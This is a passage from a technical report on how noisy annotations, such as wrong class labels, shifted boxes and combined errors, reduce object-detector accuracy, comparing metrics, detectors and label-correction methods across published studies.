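Because mAP ignores how serious a mistake is, Chan and colleagues designed their own metric, Object Precision Delta (OPD).

OPD keeps the precision-recall curve but gives wrong predictions different weights:

precision = correct predictions / (correct predictions + weighted wrong predictions)

A wrong prediction counts as 0.5 if it confuses two classes in the same broad group, such as two kinds of vehicle, and as 2 if it confuses classes from different groups. It counts as 1 if the class has no group. For a detector trained on corrupted labels, OPD also leaves out objects that the clean-trained detector got wrong.

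The weights change the scores in the earlier example, which had two real cars and three "car" predictions, the second of them wrong. With a weight of 1, the final precision is 2/3 and AP is 0.83. If the wrongly labeled object was really a truck, the weight is 0.5, so the final precision rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the area under the curve to 0.90. If it was a traffic light, the weight is 2, so the precision falls to 2/4, or 0.5, and the area to 0.75 (areas calculated for this report).

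Chan and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the class labels in COCO-Traffic and trained YOLOv3 with its larger network, DarkNet. The detector's mAP fell 9 percent, from 0.43 to 0.39, while its OPD fell 31 percent, from 0.49 to 0.34. The second OPD score leaves out the objects that the clean detector got wrong, which should have raised it, if anything. The drop in OPD therefore probably comes from confusions between unlike classes, which mAP counts as ordinary errors.

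OPD can also distinguish between detectors with the same mAP. With clean labels, the DarkNet version and a smaller MobileNet version both had an mAP of about 0.43, but their OPD scores were 0.49 and 0.59, respectively.

The size of the drop depends on the chosen weights. Chan and colleagues tried many combinations and settled on 0.5 and 2 as a balance. With a much larger gap between the weights, confusions within a group would not have affected OPD, and equal weights would have removed the distinction. They didn't derive the values from the cost of real accidents, so a 31 percent drop doesn't mean the detector became 31 percent more dangerous.

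The effect of a wrong label also depends on which class replaces the correct one. COCO-Traffic has 15 classes, and a random replacement can easily label a person as a traffic light. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues argue that human annotators rarely make such mistakes and are much more likely to misplace a box. The clean-up of Pascal VOC 2012 supports their view, since it corrected 3,215 missing boxes but only 13 wrong class labels. When people do choose the wrong class, they probably choose a similar one, as with the bus labeled "truck" in COCO. OPD would give such confusions a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, so the same number of realistic errors would probably lower OPD much less.

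## Shifted and resized boxes

The harm from a badly placed box depends mostly on how far it has moved. Small random errors make a detector's predicted boxes less precise but only slightly reduce its accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Once many labels have an IoU below 0.5 with their objects, accuracy collapses at every threshold.

### From a shift to an IoU

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Object Detection With Inaccurate Bounding Boxes*, use a rule that later studies have adopted. It changes a box's center (cx, cy), width w and height h:

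cx′ = cx + Δx · w  and  cy′ = cy + Δy · h

w′ = (1 + Δw) · w  and  h′ = (1 + Δh) · h

Each Δ is a separate random number, uniformly distributed between −r and r, and every box in the training set changes. A noise level of 40 percent means r = 0.4.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Narrowing the Gap*, move the four sides of each box independently. The left side l becomes

l′ = l + e, where e has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation γw

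The right side follows the same rule, and the top and bottom use the height instead of the width. With γ = 0.1, about two thirds of the left and right sides of boxes 100 pixels wide stay within 10 pixels of their correct position.

If a box keeps its size but moves by a share a of its width and a share b of its height, its IoU with the original is

IoU = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (2 − (1 − a)(1 − b))

Shifting a box by 10 percent of its width and height reduces its IoU with the original box to 0.68, and shifting it by 20 percent reduces it to 0.47. Resizing lowers IoU less, since a box that is still centered but 20 percent too wide and too tall has an IoU of 0.69.

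The object's size doesn't appear in this formula, so a shift of 10 percent has the same effect on a distant car as on a near one. But an error of a fixed number of pixels affects the distant car more, because its box is smaller. The next table shows the effect of moving square boxes of different sizes 2 pixels sideways and 2 pixels down (calculated here).

| Object size | IoU after the move | COCO thresholds it still passes |
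|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.62 | 3 of 10 |
| 32 pixels | 0.78 | 6 of 10 |
| 96 pixels | 0.92 | 9 of 10 |
| 160 pixels | 0.95 | 10 of 10 |

Even rounding box coordinates to whole pixels can lower the measured AP for small objects. COCO stores coordinates to fractions of a pixel. *Can we trust bounding box annotations for object detection?* (Murrugarra-Llerena, Kirsten and Jung) rounded COCO's boxes outward to whole pixels, then used the rounded boxes to score an ideal detector that reproduced the originals exactly. At an IoU threshold of 0.95, AP was 100 percent for large objects but 13.6 percent for small ones, which COCO defines as covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. At 0.75, AP for small objects was 93.5 percent.

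### Measured losses

Ryoo and colleagues' milder rule changes only some of the boxes, so their percentages aren't comparable with those from studies that move every box.

| Study | Data and detector | Error | Metric | Original labels | With shifted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pascal VOC 2007, Faster R-CNN | Every box, by up to 10, 20, 30, 40% | mAP, IoU 0.5 | 77.2 | 76.3, 71.2, 60.1, 42.5 |
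| Liu and colleagues | Pascal VOC 2007, RetinaNet | Every box, by up to 10, 20, 30, 40% | mAP, IoU 0.5 | 73.5 | 71.5, 67.5, 57.9, 45.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | COCO, Faster R-CNN | Every box, by up to 20, 40% | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 37.9 | 30.4, 10.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | COCO, FCOS | Every box, γ = 0.05, 0.1 | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 38.5 | 37.1, 33.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | COCO, Faster R-CNN | Every box, γ = 0.05, 0.1 | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 37.5 | 35.8, 33.3 |
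| Ryoo and colleagues | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 5, 10, 15, 20% of boxes | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 37.4 | 37.0, 36.6, 35.7, 35.4 |

On COCO, "20 percent" noise costs 7.5 points under one definition and 2.0 under the other.

Wang and colleagues also tested boxes that people had drawn carelessly. They had people redraw about 90,000 boxes in 12,000 COCO images, requiring only that someone else could tell which object each box marked. The errors centered on zero, their spread grew roughly in proportion to the object's size, and errors on different sides of a box were only weakly related. FCOS scored 22.8 percent when trained on the original boxes for these images and 21.2 percent when trained on the redrawn ones. Faster R-CNN fell from 23.3 to 21.8 percent. These losses, 6 to 7 percent of the original score, lie between those from the two synthetic noise levels, although the smaller training set makes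 the comparison inexact.

The losses are much larger when the evaluation requires precise boxes. In Liu and colleagues' COCO test, a noise level of 20 percent lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 7 percent at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and by 23 percent at 0.75. At 40 percent noise, the losses were 50 and 92 percent (percentages calculated for this report). The boxes that people drew carelessly had a similar but smaller effect, lowering FCOS's score by 2 percent at 0.5 and 11 percent at 0.75.

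Michielsen found the sharpest contrast between the main score and the score at a strict IoU threshold. YOLOv8's main score on Pascal VOC fell by only about 10 percent when 40 percent of the boxes were shifted. But its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.95 fell steadily from 0.14 on clean labels to 0.025 with half the boxes shifted, a loss of more than 80 percent. The main scores of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 declined almost identically, which they did not do in Michielsen's tests of the other error types.

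### How a shifted box disrupts matching

A shifted label can also damage classification. If the label for an object 100 pixels wide sits 40 pixels too far to the right, Girshick's second stage treats a region exactly on the object as background. A region exactly on the label counts as a perfect positive, although 40 percent of it is background. The detector learns to raise its score for a view that cuts off part of the object and to lower it for the correct view. In FCOS, some points inside the label now lie beside the object, and points on the object's left side become negatives.

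This reversal requires a large shift. The next table shows how often Liu and colleagues' rule moves a label far enough to drop its IoU with the object below 0.5. The shares are this report's own calculations and leave out the changes in size.

| Noise level | IoU after the largest shift | Labels with an IoU below 0.5 | Faster R-CNN's mAP on Pascal VOC, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0% | 76.3 |
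| 20% | 0.47 | 1% | 71.2 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 32% | 60.1 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 61% | 42.5 |

The score drops fastest once a large share of the labels no longer match their own objects. Raising the size of the errors from zero to 20 percent lowers the score by 6 points, and doubling it to 40 percent lowers the score by another 29.

Matching also stops random errors from averaging out completely. If labels for the same object shift sideways by up to 40 pixels in either direction, a candidate region 30 pixels to the right of the object matches only some of them. The region is a positive only if its IoU with the label is at least 0.5, which means they are at most 33 pixels apart. Only labels between 3 pixels left and 40 pixels right of the object qualify, and on average these are 18 pixels too far right. The box part therefore learns to predict a box well to the right of the object for such a region.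 If labels shift by at most 10 pixels, a region 20 pixels to the right matches all of them, and their average is correct (both cases calculated here).

The evidence on whether misplaced boxes harm classification is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that classification accuracy on Pascal VOC stayed high while localization got much worse, and they built their correction method on that difference. Zhu and colleagues argue that classification also suffers when objects are tiny. A tiny object has few well-fitting candidate regions, and moving its training box removes some of them.

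Ryoo and colleagues broke down errors at IoU 0.5 by how many points correcting each type could add. Shifting 20 percent of the boxes raised the possible gain from finding missed objects from 8.0 to 8.5 points. The gain from correcting positions rose only from 7.0 to 7.2, and the gain from correcting classes from 3.8 to 3.9. At this lenient threshold, misplaced labels mainly made the detector miss more objects. One would expect this if training had treated some correct views of objects as background.

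In pedestrian detection, the loss in accuracy also starts small and accelerates as more boxes are shifted. On EuroCity Persons, moving 10 percent of the boxes by 4 pixels both vertically and horizontally raised Faster R-CNN's miss rate from 9.4 to 9.6 percent. The miss rate rose to 9.8 percent with 20 percent of the boxes moved and to 12.3 percent with half moved. Four pixels is a large error for a narrow object. A pedestrian 40 pixels high is typically about 14 pixels wide, so the shifted box has an IoU of about 0.47 with the original, compared with about 0.86 for a pedestrian 200 pixels high (both calculated here).

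### Do small objects suffer more?

Detectors lose more accuracy on small objects than on large ones when box errors are a fixed number of pixels, but not necessarily when the errors scale with the object. The table shows the share of AP (IoU 0.5 to 0.95) that detectors lost on COCO objects of each size, calculated here from the published scores.

| Training labels | Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
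|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, up to 20% (Liu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| Synthetic, up to 40% (Liu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 74% | 72% | 69% |
| Synthetic, γ = 0.1 (Wang and colleagues) | FCOS | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Redrawn by people (Wang and colleagues) | FCOS | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| Redrawn by people (Wang and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 13% | 5% | 3% |

Synthetic errors, which scale with the object, reduce accuracy by about the same share for small, medium and large objects. Boxes that people drew carelessly reduce it several times as much for small objects as for large ones. Human errors scale only roughly with object size, and annotators can be off by a pixel or two even on small objects. Synthetic noise that scales with the object therefore probably understates the harm that careless labeling does to small objects.

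Zhu and colleagues found that moving and resizing every box in aerial photographs by up to 30 percent cut mAP for tiny objects nearly in half. They concluded that detectors of tiny objects are quite vulnerable to such errors, but the errors were proportional to the boxes, and detectors of ordinary objects do about as badly. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost 20 percent of its score at a noise level of 20 percent and 73 percent at 40 percent, so a loss of nearly half at 30 percent is about what one would expect at any size.

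Michielsen likewise attributes YOLOv8's 35 percent loss on VisDrone, with half the boxes shifted, to the dataset's small objects. But the shift distances were set as a share of the whole image, so many small objects must have effectively lost their labels. Deleting half the boxes had caused a 29 percent loss, which suggests that most of the 35 percent loss came from these lost labels. On the Brain Tumor scans, the loss also reached 35 percent, at the 40 percent noise rate. Both 35 percent figures come from single runs.

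### Random errors and constant offsets

If labels are as likely to be too far left as too far right, the detector's best prediction is still the correct position. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the detector's predictions during training with both the noisy boxes and the original ones. The predictions were always closer to the originals, which the detector was not trained on. The loss on both sets also kept falling, so the detector was learning the correct positions rather than memorizing the errors. Zhu and colleagues also observed predicted boxes that fit tiny objects better than the noisy labels did.

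A constant offset has no such remedy. If every label is shifted right by 10 percent of its width and down by 10 percent of its height, the training data contain no evidence of the error, and the detector learns the offset. If it does so perfectly, all its boxes have an IoU of 0.68 with the correct ones. Its AP is then 1 at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65 and 0 from 0.7 upward, for a COCO average of 0.40. With an offset of 20 percent, AP is 0 at every threshold (calculated here). By contrast, random errors of up to 20 percent lower Faster R-CNN's score of 77 on Pascal VOC at IoU 0.5 by only 6 points.

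If only some of the labels share an offset, the result depends on the loss formula. Suppose 30 percent of the labels for similar-looking objects are 20 pixels too far right and the rest are correct. A detector that minimizes the squared error predicts the average position, which is 6 pixels off. One that minimizes the absolute error predicts the median, which is correct until the wrong labels become the majority, and then it jumps by the full 20 pixels (calculated here). Faster R-CNN's loss treats small errors like the squared error and large ones like the absolute error. As with the truck icons, though, a few wrong labels are enough if they cover most objects of one distinctive appearance. (ShrinkBox, an attack discussed in the section on triggers, relies on this.)

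Annotators can produce consistent offsets without meaning to. In *FMG-Det*, Hannan, Doster and colleagues (2025) give the example of annotators who box an entire object when only part of it is visible and the rules ask for the visible part. They argue that such habits are easier for a model to learn than random errors. But if the habit differs from what users want, the model will learn to misplace its boxes. As with consistent extra boxes, the problem would not show up on a test set labeled by the same annotators.

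The correct box for an object can be unclear. Murrugarra-Llerena and colleagues compared the hand-drawn boxes in Pascal VOC with boxes computed from the dataset's object outlines. Some of the hand-drawn boxes included hidden parts whose position the annotator had guessed, and others covered only the main visible part. For about 15 percent of bottles, the two boxes had an IoU below 0.5. A detector that perfectly reproduced one set of boxes would lose 4 percent of its score at IoU 0.5 when tested on the other set, and more than 22 percent of its COCO average score.

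Drones with two cameras produce real box errors that fall between random errors and a constant offset. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-Based RGBT Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies paired thermal and ordinary photographs. Annotators usually label only one image of each pair, here the thermal one, and training reuses the boxes for the other. But the cameras sit in different places and don't take their pictures at exactly the same moment, so the reused boxes can be misplaced. The people in this dataset are tiny (its objects average 11.7 pixels), so a 5-pixel shift can move a box off a person's body.

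These shifts have physical causes, but they aren't constant. Riders move fast and tend to have large shifts. The direction and distance vary within a single pair of images, so moving all the boxes by the same amount would not correct the shifts. Earlier experiments used artificial shifts that were the same across the image, which is a simpler problem.

Zhang and colleagues correct the boxes during training. Among the predictions that match a label, their method picks the one with the highest class score and moves the label's center toward it, partway at first and all the way later. The choice doesn't depend on how well the prediction agrees with the current label, because that label needs correcting. This raised mAP at IoU 0.5 from 40.9 to 43.1 percent, with gains of 3.5 points for people on foot and 2.5 for riders. The gain doesn't measure all the accuracy lost to the shifts, since the detector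 also had thermal images with accurate boxes and the corrections were incomplete.

### What correction methods recover

Wang and colleagues' method averages each noisy label with the predictions around it. The corrected left side, for example, is

l_cor = (l + Σ δᵢ lᵢ) / (1 + Σ δᵢ)

where l is the label's left side, lᵢ is the left side of prediction i, and the weight δᵢ grows with the prediction's class score and its IoU with the label. Leaving the IoU out of the weight reduced AP to almost zero, because predictions for other objects entered the average. The method also needs two detectors. One learns from the noisy labels and then stays fixed while its predictions correct the labels for the other. When a single detector corrected its own labels as it trained, accuracy did not improve, even though the boxes did.

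With γ = 0.1, this raised FCOS's score on COCO's separate test images from 33.6 to 35.6 percent, compared with 38.9 percent for clean labels. It recovered 38 percent of the drop from the clean-label score for FCOS and 34 percent for Faster R-CNN (calculated here). On the boxes that people had redrawn, it added only 0.4 points for FCOS and 0.3 for Faster R-CNN.

Liu and colleagues' method, OA-MIL, adapts multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of examples and training has to work out which of them deserve it. Here the group consists of the candidate boxes that match one noisy label. The classifier picks the candidate b that looks most like the labeled class, and training uses a mixture of it and the noisy label z as the target:

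target = φ b + (1 − φ) z, with φ = min(s^7.5, 0.85)

Here s is the candidate's score. At a score of 0.5, the candidate has less than 1 percent of the weight. At 0.9 it has 45 percent, and above about 0.98 it reaches the limit of 85 percent (calculated here). The label therefore outweighs the candidate until the classifier is very confident. The method then builds new groups from the improved boxes and repeats the selection.

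With box errors of up to 40 percent on Pascal VOC, OA-MIL raised Faster R-CNN's mAP at IoU 0.5 from 42.5 to 63.8 percent, recovering 61 percent of the loss. More than half of this gain came from training the classifier to find at least one convincing candidate in each group. OA-MIL is much better at getting boxes roughly right than at making them precise. On COCO at the same noise level, it raised the stricter mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 10.3 to 18.6 percent, recovering 30 percent of the loss.

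Liu and colleagues also tested OA-MIL on a dataset of wheat heads in which about 20 percent of the training boxes had real inaccuracies. On the test images, the dataset's own accuracy measure rose from 0.509 to 0.526. With corrected training labels, it rose from 0.511 to 0.530. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a generally better detector, and the real errors had reduced accuracy very little. OA-MIL is designed only for shifted boxes, and it performs worse than ordinary training when other errors are present, as the next section describes.

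FMG-Det corrects the labels before training, using models that were not trained on the noisy dataset's labels. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, takes each noisy box and its center point as hints and proposes several outlines. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well each outlined region fits the class name. The outline with the best scores from both models becomes the new box, unless it differs too much from the old one. During training, a small network sets the mix of old and new boxes, and OA-MIL refines the result.

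Hannan and colleagues tested it on Pascal VOC at much higher noise levels than earlier work had used. The table also includes SSD-Det, a 2023 method that builds on OA-MIL.

| Noise level | Faster R-CNN | OA-MIL | SSD-Det | Corrected boxes only | FMG-Det |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 69.3 |
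| 60% | 19.3 | 35.5 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 62.6 |
| 80% | 13.5 | 16.2 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| 100% | 19.0 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 44.0 | 46.5 |

At 40 percent noise, FMG-Det recovers about three quarters of the lost mAP. At 20 percent, which is closer to what careless annotators might produce, it recovers only a quarter, while SSD-Det recovers more than two thirds (calculated here). On clean labels, FMG-Det lowers mAP by 1.6 points because Segment Anything sometimes outlines only part of an object or includes some background. On COCO, FMG-Det and SSD-Det score about the same at 40 percent noise (26.9 and 27.1), but FMG-Det scores far higher at 80 percent (15.7 against 1.5).

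Box errors do more harm when examples are scarce. With ten labeled examples of each new class, a noise level of 20 percent cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on those classes from 63.0 to 49.5 percent. This is a relative loss of 21 percent, compared with 7 percent on the full dataset. The base classes used in its earlier training had the same noise. FMG-Det reached 57.4 percent in this test.

Correcting boxes this way took 1.4 seconds per image on Pascal VOC and 2.5 on COCO, on one graphics processor. The approach depends on Segment Anything working well on the images, which is less certain for medical scans, for example. It also fails when a box doesn't overlap its object, because Segment Anything then tends to outline the background or a neighboring object.

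## Several kinds of error at once, and differences between detectors

Real datasets usually contain several kinds of error at once. When Bernhard and Schubert matched a public inventory of Edmonton's trees to aerial photographs, many boxes were in the wrong place and many trees had no box. When errors are few, the total drop in detector performance is the sum of the drops each kind causes alone, as it would be if they acted independently, but at higher error rates it can be much larger.

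### Do the losses add up?

Ryoo and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with missing boxes, extra boxes, wrong classes and shifted boxes together, each at the same rate. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Rate of each type | Errors per 100 original boxes | Fully correct labels, out of 100 | mAP | Combined loss | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
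| 0% | 0 | 100 | 37.4 | – | – |
| 5% | 20 | 86 | 35.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 40 | 73 | 33.1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 15% | 60 | 61 | 29.9 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 80 | 51 | 26.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 120 | 34 | 16.2 | 21.2 | – |
| 40% | 160 | 22 | 1.0 | 36.4 | – |

We calculated the second, third and last columns for this report. For the third, we assumed that the error types affect boxes independently, so some boxes have two errors.

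At the "20 percent" setting, only about half of the labels are fully correct. This explains much of the 10.8-point loss, because the same errors cause losses totaling 6.6 points when each type is in a separate dataset. Ryoo and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points to synergy between the error types, but each additional error might do more harm when there are already many, whatever its type.

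In their results, mixing the errors does no extra harm at 5 percent of each type. The mixed dataset then has 20 errors per 100 boxes, as many as a dataset with 20 percent of a single type. The mixture lowers the score by 1.7 points, and the single types lower it by 0.9 to 2.4 points, or 1.65 on average.

There is no such comparison for 80 errors per 100 boxes, but Wu and colleagues' results on Pascal VOC show that even a single type of error can do more harm per error as errors become more common. For every 10 percent of boxes deleted, their detector lost 1.5 points when 30 percent were missing and 2.4 points when half were missing, an increase of 61 percent. On COCO, the combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 64 percent (both percentages are calculated here). The datasets and metrics differ, but an excess of this size could arise without the different types of error making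 each other worse.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations*, tested two types of error in many combinations. They gave up to 60 percent of the boxes in Pascal VOC a wrong class and moved the coordinates of every box by up to 40 percent of its width or height. Faster R-CNN reached these mAP scores at IoU 0.5:

| Box noise | No wrong classes | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
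|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| Up to 20% | 75.5 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Up to 40% | 59.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.9 |

Here the losses from wrong classes and box noise roughly add up. At 40 percent, wrong classes alone lower the score by 8.9 points and box noise alone lowers it by 18.9. Together they lower it by 28.2, close to the sum of 27.8. In the other five combinations, the joint loss is a little smaller than the sum (this report's calculation).

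Chadwick and Newman combined missing, extra and shifted boxes on KITTI. AP for cars fell from 0.629 to 0.457 at a noise probability of 0.25 and to 0.317 at 0.5. Each loss is only about a tenth larger than the sum of the losses from the three kinds of error tested separately (calculated here), although this test added at most one extra box per image.

If there is real synergy, it probably comes from combining missing boxes with many extra ones, since only Ryoo and colleagues did that. Missing boxes cause some objects to be treated as background, and extra boxes cause some background to be labeled as objects. Either type alone corrupts only one of the two categories, while together they corrupt both. The error breakdown from Ryoo and colleagues fits this explanation. With any single type of error at 20 percent, removing detections of plain background could gain about 4 points at IoU 0.5, but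 with all four types it could gain 7.2.

Faster R-CNN practically stops working at 40 percent of each type of error, well before the labels lose all useful information. A clear car has a 60 percent chance of keeping its box and, if it does, a 60 percent chance of keeping its class, so an idealized classifier would give it a "car" score of about 0.36, well above that of plain road (calculated here, ignoring shifts). Wrong classes and misplaced boxes alone don't seem to be enough to cause this failure, because Li and colleagues' detector still reached 29.7 percent at IoU 0.5 on COCO with both at 40 percent, while Ryoo and colleagues' detector reached 1.5 percent.

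### Which detectors cope best

Ryoo and colleagues ran the same combined test on other detectors. In the table, OHEM is Faster R-CNN trained with hard example mining. ATSS is a one-stage detector that sets a separate IoU threshold for each labeled box, and DINO is based on DETR.

| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Share of clean score kept at 20% | Share kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
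| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 33.1 | 26.6 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 71% | 3% |
| OHEM | 37.7 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 13.1 | 0.3 | 67% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 1.8 | 76% | 5% |
| FCOS | 36.5 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 23.4 | 9.0 | 81% | 25% |
| ATSS | 39.4 | 36.1 | 32.4 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 82% | 30% |
| DINO | 49.0 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 29.7 | 15.5 | 74% | 32% |

DINO has the highest score at every noise rate, but at 20 percent noise it loses 12.5 points, more than Faster R-CNN does. ATSS and FCOS keep a larger share of the scores they get with clean labels (shares calculated for this report). DINO is still the better choice for someone who has to train on noisy labels, because it finds the most objects. The size of the loss matters more when deciding whether to clean the labels, since cleaning them would gain 12.5 points with DINO and 7.0 with ATSS.

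Hard example mining helps slightly on clean labels and hurts at every noise rate, as it did when boxes were only missing. RetinaNet and FCOS are both one-stage detectors and perform similarly on clean labels, but FCOS is 6.3 points ahead at 30 percent noise. Ryoo and colleagues link this gap to RetinaNet's anchors, but note that different anchor settings might change the result.

The backbone matters about as much. Ryoo and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN four different ones:

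| Backbone | 0% | 10% | 20% | Share kept at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 26.6 | 71% |
| DCNv2 | 41.4 | 36.6 | 27.4 | 66% |
| Swin Transformer | 41.2 | 37.9 | 32.2 | 78% |
| ConvNeXt | 43.0 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 81% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, leads ResNet-50 by 5.6 points on clean labels and by 8.2 at a noise rate of 20 percent. DCNv2's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from 4.0 points to 0.8. DCNv2 learns from the training data which parts of the image to sample, so bad labels can also cause it to sample the wrong parts.

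Faster R-CNN confuses background with objects with all four backbones. At the 20 percent rate, removing its background detections would gain 7.1 to 9.2 points, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 for RetinaNet, FCOS, ATSS and DINO. This suggests the weakness comes from the two-stage design or its training, although the comparison doesn't include clean-label figures for the other detectors.

### One stage or two

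Four studies compared one-stage and two-stage detectors, and they disagree:

| Study | Detectors | Errors | Which design did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | RetinaNet; Faster R-CNN with OHEM | Missing boxes only | Two-stage at 21 and 39% missing; equal at 65% |
| Ryoo and colleagues | RetinaNet and FCOS; Faster R-CNN | All four types together | One-stage from 20% of each type |
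| Michielsen | YOLOv8; Faster R-CNN | Each type alone | Mostly one-stage; equal for shifted boxes |
| Chan and colleagues | Two versions of YOLOv3; Faster R-CNN | Each type alone | Depends on the dataset |

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the background recalibration loss, credit random sampling of background for two-stage detectors' advantage when boxes are missing. With 39 percent of Pascal VOC's boxes missing, their two-stage detector lost 6.1 points at IoU 0.5, while RetinaNet lost 9.4. But random sampling can't explain this difference, because their two-stage detector used online hard example mining (OHEM) instead. With 65 percent missing, the two-stage detector scored 59.7 and RetinaNet scored 59.8.

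In Ryoo and colleagues' test, the two-stage detector's training labels also included wrong classes, shifted boxes and extra boxes. The result fits their suspicion that the detector is more sensitive because it uses every label twice, but it is weak evidence for a general difference between the designs. Faster R-CNN was ahead of RetinaNet at 10 percent and only a point behind at 20 percent, a smaller gap than the one between RetinaNet and FCOS.

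Michielsen's comparison is less even, since YOLOv8 had the benefit of pretraining on COCO and much longer training.

Chan and colleagues conclude that one-stage detectors are more robust in scenes with many objects. Their test images contain an average of 7.2 objects in COCO-Traffic, 5.4 in the chest X-rays and 1.4 in the simulated CARLA scenes. The smaller YOLOv3 did best on COCO-Traffic and the two-stage Faster R-CNN did best on CARLA, which is consistent with their conclusion. But Faster R-CNN also scored highest on the X-rays, which Chan and colleagues list among the crowded datasets that favor one-stage detectors.

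The comparisons rely mainly on scores after corruption, which partly reflect how good each detector was before it. With clean labels, Faster R-CNN scored nine points of mAP below the smaller YOLOv3 on COCO-Traffic but about four points above it on the X-rays. The three datasets also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of crowding.

Combining designs often worked better than choosing one. Chan and colleagues ran all three detectors and kept a box if a majority predicted it. On average, this raised their own metric, OPD, by 34 percent over the individual detectors. On CARLA, though, the two weaker YOLOv3 detectors formed the majority against Faster R-CNN, and the ensemble did worse than Faster R-CNN alone. Running three detectors also takes more memory and time, which matters in a car.

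### Dataset size and pretraining

The same noise rate seems to do more harm in a small dataset. Hannan and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. In their test with ten examples per new class, box errors reduced the score by three times as large a share as on the full dataset. Michielsen's Brain Tumor results are consistent with this, but those scans also differ from the larger datasets in content.

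One likely reason is that errors average out only over many examples. Suppose 40 percent of buses are labeled "truck". The chance that at least half are mislabeled is 37 percent among ten training buses that look alike, but only about 3 percent among a hundred (calculated here).

More data can therefore help even if its labels are no better. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching*, Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) labeled KITTI with OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects from text descriptions. Their detector reached an mAP of 38.3 percent at IoU 0.5 with 60 percent of the images and 46.6 percent with all of them, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off. True labels helped far more. Using them for a tenth of the data added 11.4 points, while increasing the share of machine-labeled images used from 90 to 100 percent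 added 2.4. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that OWLv2 missed some kinds of objects, so adding more of its labels doesn't supply the missing ones.

Pretraining probably helps too, since a detector that already recognizes common shapes has less to learn from the noisy labels. Michielsen's YOLOv8, pretrained on COCO, lost little accuracy on Pascal VOC, while Chadwick and Newman's SSD, trained from scratch, lost more from most errors. This evidence is indirect because the two experiments also used different data and rules for injecting errors, and neither trained the same detector both with and without pretraining.

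### What robust training recovers

Standard co-teaching, in which two networks select the easiest training examples for each other, keeps or discards whole images. This wastes correct boxes and filters less accurately than Chadwick and Newman's per-object version. Suppose half the labels are wrong and the method could identify every wrong one. It discards exactly half of each batch, so it keeps some errors whenever more than half of a batch is wrong. With four images per batch, an average of 19 percent of the kept images would be wrong, compared with 9 percent of the kept objects if it sorted 20 objects separately (calculated here).

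The per-object version selects separately for the three parts of SSD's loss, which cover positives, hard negatives and box coordinates. Without this separation, the networks could lower their loss by discarding every positive and predicting only background. Separate selection also lets the method discard hard negatives that lie on unlabeled cars.

| Training on KITTI, AP for cars | Noise probability 0.25 | Noise probability 0.5 |
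|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.457 | 0.317 |
| Standard co-teaching | 0.527 | 0.368 |
| Per-object co-teaching | 0.666 | 0.605 |

At the higher noise level, with missing, extra and shifted boxes together, the per-object version recovers 92 percent of the lost score (calculated for this report). At the lower level, it beats the clean-label score of 0.629, but Chadwick and Newman say that wider metrics don't confirm this.

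The gain was far smaller on real labeling errors. Chadwick and Newman had an existing detector label 17,553 frames of their own driving footage, using a zoom camera to find distant vehicles. On hand-labeled test images, per-object co-teaching raised AP at IoU 0.5 from 0.302 to 0.327. Many of the test objects were tiny, which kept all the scores low. An automatic labeler tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes them hard to filter out.

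Bhaskar and colleagues applied the same idea to a pair of YOLOv5 detectors. The table shows mAP at IoU 0.5 on KITTI and two other driving datasets, BDD100K and ACDC, the last of which includes images taken in fog, rain and other bad conditions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training on OWLv2's labels | Standard co-teaching | Per-object co-teaching | Ordinary training on true labels | Share of gap closed |
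|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 31.1 | 39.4 | 46.6 | 90.3 | 26% |
| BDD100K | 32.1 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 56% |
| ACDC | 20.1 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 76% |

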